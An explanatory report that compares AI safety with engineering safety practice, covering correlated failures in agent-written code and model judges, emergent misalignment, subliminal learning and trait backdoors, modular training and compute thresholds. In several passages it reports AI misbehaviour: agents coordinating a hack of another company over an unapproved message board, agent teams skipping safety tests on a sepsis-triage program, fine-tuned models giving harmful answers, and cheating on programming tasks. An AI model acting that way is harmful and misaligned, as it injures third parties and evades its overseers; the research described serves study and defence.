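Voting did improve reliability. On average, three of the students' programs voting together failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. Knight and Leveson objected only to relying on the method for extreme reliability, such as the one failure in 10⁹ hours that regulators want from airliners. Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment could justify assuming independence at that level, so redundancy doesn't remove the limit on testing.

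### Some inputs are hard for everyone

The students had worked separately, so why did their programs fail together? Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered an explanation. Imagine all the programs that different programmers might write from one specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If someone picks two of these programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs, this gives

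P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the prediction for independent failures. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, a tenth of programs fail on each hard input, and none fail on the rest. An average program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² of the inputs, or 1 in 10,000. This is the same rate as for the two pumps, although no single event has disabled both programs and neither programmer has influenced the other.

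A third program would help more than a third pump, because all three programs would fail together on only 1 input in 100,000. But voting can also make failure more likely. On an input where 60 per cent of programs fail, a majority vote of three programs fails 65 per cent of the time.

### The same specification, forty years later

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI agents in place of the students. They kept the original specification, the 200 entry tests and the million random inputs. They used five agent systems and 23 language models, and had each model write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests.

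Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if failures were independent. For the students' programs, the ratio was about 10. However, one agent-written program distorts this comparison. It failed 10,469 times, so about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures would have involved it. Among programs written in the same language, joint failures were 17 to 155 times as common as expected.

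Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than the smallest circle containing them when the points form a long, flat triangle. This mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Some programs did get an ambiguous rule about angles wrong, but the circle mistake seems to be an error in geometry, like the students' mistakes.

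Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. About 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of the individual programs, and the mean number of failures fell by two-thirds. The figures below for independent failures are estimates from the published failure counts.

| Mean failures per million inputs | Students' programs | Agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
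| One program | 700 | 387 |
| Majority of three | 40 | 131 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The agents' programs were better than the students' individually but worse in groups of three. The comparison is rough because the two research teams generated their random inputs separately. Much of the agents' gain from voting came from outvoting the one bad program, which contributed 218 of the average 387 failures per program. The other 47 programs averaged 173.

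Ron and colleagues conclude that voting between agent-written programs is useful in practice, and it limited the damage from a bad program. No group of three failed more than 419 times. But a typical group failed about 400 times as often as an engineer would have predicted by multiplying the individual failure rates.

### Voting on other programming problems

All of these results come from one specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. Programs that failed any of three basic tests were discarded. On average, 88 per cent of the remaining programs were fully correct, and a majority vote among five programs raised this to 91 per cent. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have raised it to about 95 per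 cent, so voting achieved 44 per cent of the gain that independence would have given.

When all the programs came from one model, the fraction was 0.27 with three programs and 0.24 with five. Asking the model for an unconventional solution made little difference. Combining different models helped more, but no combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair reached 97 per cent, while one of its members, GPT-OSS, reached 98 per cent alone.

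Programs can also share a fault without failing on the same tests. In one problem, 34 partly wrong programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of the programs had the same fault. They used only the grid's overall dimensions and ignored how its values were arranged. Judged by their failure patterns alone, the programs would have seemed more diverse than they were.

### Shared errors in answers and judgments

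Models also share errors when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42.3 and 12.7 per cent.

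Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two, so a customer who bought both for diversity would have had no warning that their errors overlapped.

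Comparing the models with random guessing somewhat overstates how alike they are, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. People would also agree on some wrong answers more often than random guessers would. Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and attributes the agreement to flaws in the test.

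It is not clear whether better models will fail more independently. In programming tests by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models had more distinctive failures, but Kim and colleagues found the opposite. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same tests and left out the largest frontier models.

Shared errors matter for safety because developers often use language models to check other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth about

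k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6, just as correlated molecules limit how steady an average can become. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. People's errors were correlated too, but less so. Over three tasks, the equivalent figures for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

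Choosing a checker from another company may not help much either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each checker accepts 10 per cent of false claims, independent checkers would both accept 1 per cent. With a correlation of 0.36 they would both accept 4.2 per cent, and with 0.26 they would still accept 3.3 per cent. Those are the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across model families, using detectors that read the models' internal signals. The actual share of false claims that both detectors accepted was 9.8 per cent within families and 8.9 per cent across them. With another type of detector, the share was slightly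 higher across families. A more accurate checker from the same family could therefore be the better choice.

### Thousands of identical copies

Copies of one language model share all its faults, but random sampling can lead them to answer the same request differently, which makes them look more independent than they are.

Suppose a model answers 1 per cent of requests wrongly. If every request carried the same 1 per cent risk and the copies failed independently, a majority of three copies would be wrong only 0.03 per cent of the time. If the model always fails on the same 1 per cent of requests, the majority is wrong 1 per cent of the time, however many copies vote. Real models fall somewhere in between. Eckhardt and Lee's formula still applies if θ(x) is the chance that the model fails on request x. In Kelly's tests, a model that got a prompt right once usually got it right again, so the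 difficulty varied a great deal between prompts. Nogueira's figure of 0.24 for programs from one model shows how little voting helps in such a case.

Identical faults also matter in a large deployment where the copies never vote. If 1,000 lorries have brakes that wear out at different times, the operator can learn from the first failure and inspect the rest. But a prompt that makes one copy of a model misbehave will probably work on all the others, and an attacker can send it to thousands within minutes. Some copies may refuse by chance, but the attacker can try those again.

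### When agents affect one another

Agents that communicate can also change each other's behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used an unapproved message board to coordinate a hack of another company. Even without coordinating, agents can make a team less safe if each leaves a problem for another to solve.

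*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in this task if missed. They were asked to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a perfect program, which would treat 27 of the 100 test patients, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

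Teams generally chose less safely than single agents. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, programs built by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs built by single agents. With two older models, the difference was 5 points or less. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent or from the same team's results on another task.

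Teams of agents running on Mythos Preview tested the whole program less often than single agents did, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix what they found. Eight programmers who each had an independent 30 per cent chance of testing the finished program would be more likely than one to notice that it was dangerous, because at least one of them would test it 94 per cent of the time. The agents, however, tended to stay within their assigned parts of the work. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people.

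Across all five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams' programs. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points, so these behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. However, the language model that labelled the behaviours had access to each program's results, which may have biased its reading of the transcripts. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

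Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code. But the team then depends heavily on that agent, which runs on the same model as the others and shares their faults.

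## Fire barriers, and changes that spread through a whole network

Engineers can protect two pumps from the same fire by moving them apart, because heat, water and electric current all need a path to travel along. The path might be a pipe, a wire or a shared wall, and a fire door or a few metres of bare concrete can block it. An analyst can therefore study one room by listing what enters and leaves it, without tracing every effect through the plant.

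In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. His example is a well-insulated building whose rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in one room reach the same temperature within hours, while the rooms take days to even out. Someone predicting the temperatures over an afternoon can treat each room separately. Over a week, they need only each room's average temperature.

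This greatly reduces the number of interactions to examine. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might interact. If the parts form ten groups of ten that affect each other only as wholes, there are 450 pairs of parts within the groups and 45 pairs of groups to examine, a tenth as many. Simon warned that if some complex systems lack this structure, they may largely escape our understanding, because nobody could follow all the interactions.

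### The fire at Browns Ferry

The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had two divisions of emergency equipment, so that one could work if the other failed. On 22 March 1975, workers were resealing a hole where cables ran through the wall between reactor 1's building and the cable spreading room, below the control room. *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975), a bulletin from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that they were using a candle to check for air leaks. The flame ignited the polyurethane foam of the temporary seal, and the fire spread along the cables.

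The fire started at about 12.20. According to the NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry*, instruments for the emergency cooling systems were behaving strangely about 20 minutes later. The operator shut the reactor down at 12.51, and three minutes later the plant lost electrical boards that powered cooling equipment. Nuclear Engineering International reports that circuits in both divisions failed. Lochbaum (2016) recounts in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that reactor 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems and reactor 2 lost most of its. The operators kept reactor 1's core cool by improvising with a pump from another system.

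The fire burned for over six hours. The NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) says that early use of water would have shortened it significantly, but regulators had feared that water would cause short circuits and had encouraged plants to install carbon dioxide systems instead.

The fire spread only where there was fuel and air, so locality held. The engineers had been wrong about which parts were neighbours. The two divisions had separate pumps, but cables for both ran through the area that burned. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*, rules introduced in 1980 addressed this by requiring owners to assume a fire in each area of the plant and show that at least one system capable of cooling the core would survive. A plant with 200 areas needs 200 analyses, which is manageable.

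### Three features in two dimensions

A standard language model has no equivalent of these areas. Every token passes through every layer and uses nearly all the parameters, so no two parts of the network are far apart in the way two rooms can be.

A network would still be easier to analyse if each neuron represented one feature, meaning a property of the input such as "this text is in French", but many neurons respond to several unrelated features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies a likely reason, called superposition. A layer's internal state is a list of numbers, and each number is one dimension. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

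Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in two numbers. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the active features by adding their directions. To read a feature back, it multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the two products, and replaces a negative result with zero.

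| Active features | Stored numbers | Readings for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when one feature is active at a time but fails completely when all three are, so it suits features that are rarely active. When Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions, it kept only the two most important if the features were often active. If each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

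With n features in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two directions is at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

according to Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. For three features in two dimensions this gives one half, so no arrangement beats the one above. For 50,000 features in 4,000 dimensions the limit is only about 0.015, so a large network can pack in many features with little interference. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open language models and found strong superposition in all of them.

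Superposition makes it difficult to remove one feature without affecting others. Suppose a developer tries to remove A by setting the first stored number to zero. A disappears, but the reading for B when only B is active falls from 1 to 0.75, and the same happens to C.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The best-known example of a narrow change with broad effects is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

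The rate of such answers was 20 per cent on eight questions the researchers selected afterwards for showing interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* points out that it was 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance, so the lower figure is the fairer estimate.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. In one, the same requests were answered with secure code. In the other, the answers contained the same insecure code as the harmful set, but users explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment. Since the second had the same answers as the harmful set, the insecure code alone was evidently not enough to cause the misalignment, and the researchers suggested that the model had learned something about the intentions behind the code.

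*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives evidence for a similar explanation. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into a few active features from a long list. Of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most influential was active on text by toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance caused the same broad misalignment as training on insecure code.

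In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 per cent. They traced the features to web pages about villains and domination. On this account, fine-tuning spreads its effects by strengthening one feature that many kinds of answer depend on. This differs from superposition, in which unrelated features interfere, but it equally prevents changes from staying local.

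*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models and linked it to model size. All four large models tested in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), including GPT-4.1 and one with 397 billion parameters, became less aligned after training on insecure code.

Developers can sometimes avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early. In five of the seven training runs where misalignment appeared, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found an earlier point at which the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the coding task and was still aligned. Early stopping never worked as well for reckless medical advice, which misaligned all 12 models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned.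 The two results are compatible if the last part of the fit causes the misalignment.

Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment by fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples, but Dubiński and colleagues found that such repairs can leave it in place for prompts that resemble the training data. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 90 per cent of the mix was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25 per cent when the researchers asked for the answer formatted as a Python string. With only 20 per cent insecure code, the rate for answers in that format was still 22 per cent.

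Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better, leaving a rate of misaligned answers of about 0.4 per cent with the Python format. The second of the original controls also caused more misalignment than it had first appeared to, since a GPT-4.1 model trained on it gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class.

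In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. An engineer who replaces a pump can follow its pipes and wires to find what else to check, but a developer who had trained on these recipes would have had to think to ask about fishing trips to find this problem.

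### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Emergent misalignment comes from visibly bad training data, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by telling it that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then filtered the output and fine-tuned a "student" model on it. The student often named cats as its favourite animal, although the data contained only numbers. They showed that misalignment could pass from model to model in the same way. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model.

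Shared parameters could produce such an effect. Suppose a network's choice of numbers depends on a + b and its preference for cats depends on a alone. The teacher's training has raised a by 1, which shifts its numbers by 1. If a student starts with the original a and b and is trained only to match the teacher's numbers, both parameters will rise by 0.5. Its preference for cats therefore rises by 0.5, although nothing in its data concerned cats. If other parameters controlled the student's preference for cats, training on the same numbers would not change it.

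Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for a teacher and student that start from the same parameters, and they found no transfer between models that started from different ones. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the two models need not share their starting parameters, training text, size or architecture, so the account based on shared starting parameters is incomplete. It also rules out the explanation in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, which attributed the transfer to a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters.

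The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent after training on unrelated data. Another student learned a backdoor that made it answer in French after a female name. This took 4.5 million number sequences, or 90,000 if the training data also included the teacher's probabilities for the most likely tokens. A trait can also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that a student's preference sometimes rose more for another colour than for the teacher's favourite.

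A developer can't stop such a trait from spreading by searching the data for mentions of it, but some other barriers work. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. But shuffling a computer program or a proof would ruin it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that most of the transfer also disappears if training ignores the few tokens that teachers with different traits would predict differently. To find those tokens, a developer needs some idea of which traits to compare.

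### Facts that researchers can find and edit

Networks do have some local structure. The super weights, whose removal wrecks a whole model, are an extreme case. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, 2023) gives a more useful example. Removing small sets of parameters from GPT-2 models, less than 2 per cent of those searched, suppressed chosen facts and left most other abilities intact.

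Researchers can also locate a fact by causal tracing. One model completed a sentence about the location of the Space Needle with "Seattle" 92 per cent of the time. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" reduced this to 0.1 per cent. The researchers then restored the original internal values a few layers at a time. The layers that most increased the probability of "Seattle" when restored seemed to be where the model stored the fact, and so the natural place to change it.

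*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At layer 6, edits that replaced a true answer with a false one achieved 99 per cent of the possible increase in the false answer's probability. But these edits were no more successful for facts that tracing had located at that layer, and the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result explained only another 0.1 per cent.

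A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that someone has found where a fact is stored. Knowing in more detail what each component does may help, though. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) found that edits to the components that look up a fact held up better under varied tests than edits to the components that later extract the answer.

Researchers have also traced circuits, the chains of internal features behind particular answers, in commercial models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the best of these methods doesn't fully explain what determines the targets of attention, and gives clean results only for one prompt at a time. A safety analyst needs circuits that also hold for untested prompts.

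### Training networks to have compartments

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get such circuits by forcing most parameters to be exactly zero during training. In their sparsest models, about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. On 20 simple programming tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. The circuit that selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text has 12 components and 9 connections.

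Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. In a very small-scale example of predictive safety analysis, the researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average and predicted that the model would then close the brackets wrongly. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. Even in sparse models, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found a readable meaning for at most 20 to 30 per cent of the nonzero parameters with a large effect on the loss, compared with 0 to 3 per cent in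 ordinary models.

Gradient routing takes much less compute because it separates only chosen subjects. During training, text on a sensitive subject updates only a reserved set of parameters, which the developer can later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used it to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The method slowed the learning of everything else by 6 per cent. The model needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to relearn the biology, as many as a model trained on strictly filtered text needed. A model whose knowledge of biology had been deleted after training by a standard method needed only 13 million.

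In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A company could then keep the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and turn it off for everyone else. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on its subject. Producing the five versions they tested as separate filtered models would have taken five times as much training.

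The method also tolerates some missing labels. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, a model with its modules deleted did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through, because the whole network had learned from the unlabelled text. Roland and colleagues suggest that once a module specialises in a subject, similar unlabelled text mostly updates that module. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly confined cheating on programming tasks to removable parts.

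These modules are the closest thing a language model has to the fire areas of a nuclear plant, but a developer has to decide before training starts what to confine. Nobody had reserved parameters for the toxic characters that training on insecure code brought out in GPT-4o. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation survives the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some subjects may not separate at all, because the same knowledge can serve different purposes. Making a vaccine and making a biological weapon draw on much of the same knowledge, and no method can delete it for one purpose and keep it for the other.

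## Explosives stores and the search for a quantity that limits AI harm

A removable module protects people only from dangers that the developer thought of before training. Engineers need less foresight to protect people from an explosives store. Lightning, a dropped shell, a fire or a saboteur could set it off, and nobody can list every possible cause. But energy is conserved, so the explosion can't release more energy than the store contained. Engineers can weigh the explosives, calculate the worst blast and keep houses far enough away. The weight is a bounding quantity, a measurable amount that caps the harm a system can do however it fails.

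### How far away to build the houses

The US Department of Defense's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025) calculates distances with the formula

D = K·W^(1/3)

where D is the distance in feet, W is the weight of explosive in pounds, and K depends on how much damage the planner is willing to accept. The cube root appears because a blast spreads through a volume that grows with the cube of the distance. At twice the distance, the energy has spread through eight times as much air. Eight times the explosive therefore needs twice the distance to give the same peak pressure, a scaling that tests have confirmed, according to the military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/14*.

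| K | Distance for 1,000 lb | Distance for 8,000 lb | Expected effect of the blast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 ft | 120 ft | Ordinary buildings destroyed, people killed |
| 18 | 180 ft | 360 ft | Damage to buildings of about half their replacement cost or more |
| 40 | 400 ft | 800 ft | Damage of about 5 per cent, many broken windows |
| 328 | 3,280 ft | 6,560 ft | Fewer than 1 per cent of windows broken |

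For houses near a store of up to 100,000 pounds, K is 40. At that distance, the blast would still break about 85 per cent of small windows facing it, so the distance is a compromise between safety and land use. Planners must also consider fragments, heat and ground shock, and use the greatest distance that any effect requires. The British Ministry of Defence's *DSA 03.OME Part 2 (JSP 482)* (2019) uses the same cube-root rule with its own values of K.

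Planners can reduce the distance by dividing the store. If barriers prevent one stack from setting off the next, eight stacks of 1,000 pounds need only the 400 feet that one stack would. Without barriers, planners must add the weights together. Two stacks also count as one for a building to their side if they explode less than about 40 milliseconds apart, because their blast waves merge.

The total energy limits the damage an explosion can do, but the actual damage also depends on how quickly that energy is released. A thousand pounds of TNT releases about 1.9 billion joules, roughly as much as burning a car's full tank of petrol. As an exception to the distance rule, planners disregard how far a rocket could fly if it ignited in the store, because no practical separation would cover its range.

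### Reactors and chemical plants

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive products of fission continue to decay. A common approximation gives this decay heat as a fraction of full power:

P/P₀ = 0.066 × (t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2))

Here t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T is the number of seconds the reactor had run. For a reactor that had produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year, the formula gives about 32 megawatts after an hour and 14 after a day. Over the first day this adds up to about 1.7 × 10¹² joules, enough to heat and boil away some 640 tonnes of water. An engineer can therefore size the emergency water supply without knowing why the reactor shut down.

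The engineer still has to count every source of energy. If a reactor's fuel gets too hot, its zirconium casing reacts with steam, which releases more heat and produces hydrogen. Hydrogen explosions wrecked reactor buildings at Fukushima in 2011.

Regulators set quantity thresholds for hazardous chemicals. Under the EU's Seveso III directive of 2012, a site with at least 10 tonnes of chlorine must meet basic duties to prevent major accidents, and a site with at least 25 tonnes must also write a safety report. The thresholds for phosgene, which is much more poisonous, are 0.3 and 0.75 tonnes. If a site holds several toxic substances, the operator divides the quantity of each by its threshold and adds the results, and the duties apply if the sum is at least 1. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 0.15 tonnes of phosgene has the basic duties because 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, even though neither chemical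 reaches its own threshold. The stock limits how much can leak, though the number of people poisoned also depends on the wind and on who lives nearby.

### Injury as a transfer of energy

In 1961 the psychologist James Gibson argued that only a transfer of energy can injure a living thing, and that the energy is always mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. The physician William Haddon independently reached a similar view three months later. Haddon explains in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* that a few injuries fit this account less neatly. Carbon monoxide, for example, interferes with the body's use of energy, and frostbite comes from a lack of heat.

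Haddon listed ten strategies for reducing damage. An engineer can control the source of the energy by storing less explosive, its path by adding distance or a barrier, or its target by strengthening the houses. The last two strategies are emergency care and repair. Haddon stressed that these measures can work before anyone fully understands the causes. Pasteurisation, for example, makes milk safe even if nobody knows which microbes were in it. Such measures would be very useful for language models, since nobody can list all the ways they might fail.

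In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson objected that the energy model leaves out losses caused by missing or wrong information. One of her examples is an airliner that crashed while approaching Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot wanted a radio beacon called Rozo and typed R, which the flight computer matched to a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. The energy that destroyed it came from its own speed and height, which it also needed on every safe flight. The energy limit was correct but didn't help the crew, because the danger lay in where the aircraft went.

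Other losses hardly involve energy. A computer uses about as much electricity to transfer £10 million as to transfer £10. Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control, an approach that *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) develops for today's computer-controlled plants. Her approach covers accidents like the one at Cali, but it doesn't provide a cap. Analysts have to work out which commands would be unsafe in which circumstances, so they again depend on foreseeing what could go wrong.

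### Weighing a model by its training

A quantity that does for AI what the weight of explosive does for a store would have to be measurable before any accident, set an upper limit on the harm, and be unable to grow unnoticed. Regulators have mostly chosen training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per training token. This gives about 6 × 10²³ operations for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

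Regulators applying the EU's AI Act presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 17 times as many as Chinchilla's (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer then has extra safety duties but can contest the presumption. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. It is less clear whether the rules cover a model that a company uses only internally. Andrš (2026) raises this question in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* because an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role when OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face in July.

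Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that the US Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026. But California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law, as passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

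Training computation is fairly easy to measure. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), developers can also estimate it before they build a model, and the companies running the computers could verify it. But the report advises against using it alone, partly because it ignores how people distribute and use the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a very imperfect proxy for risk, suitable for deciding which models deserve a closer look but not whether a risky activity may go ahead. EU legislators seem to agree, since Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, describes computation as only one of the relevant approximations for what a model can do.

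Several developments weaken even this approximation:

- Developers keep finding better algorithms. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ after a little over three years. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust its threshold as methods and hardware improve, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) cites a warning that such thresholds may quickly become obsolete.
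- In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, so the new model can gain abilities for much less computation than the stronger one took. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, EU guidelines tell developers to include the original model's computation when they check whether a distilled version counts as a general-purpose model. But a developer who distils a competitor's model may not know that figure.
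- Users can spend more computation when they run a model. Letting it try a problem many times, for example, can greatly increase its chance of success without changing its training total.

Falling costs are a separate problem. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of running a model also depends on chip prices, software efficiency and model size, so this estimate doesn't measure training computation. As the cost falls, more people can afford a given ability and can use it more often. At that rate, a budget that pays for 1,000 attempts at a task this year would pay for about 13,000 next year.

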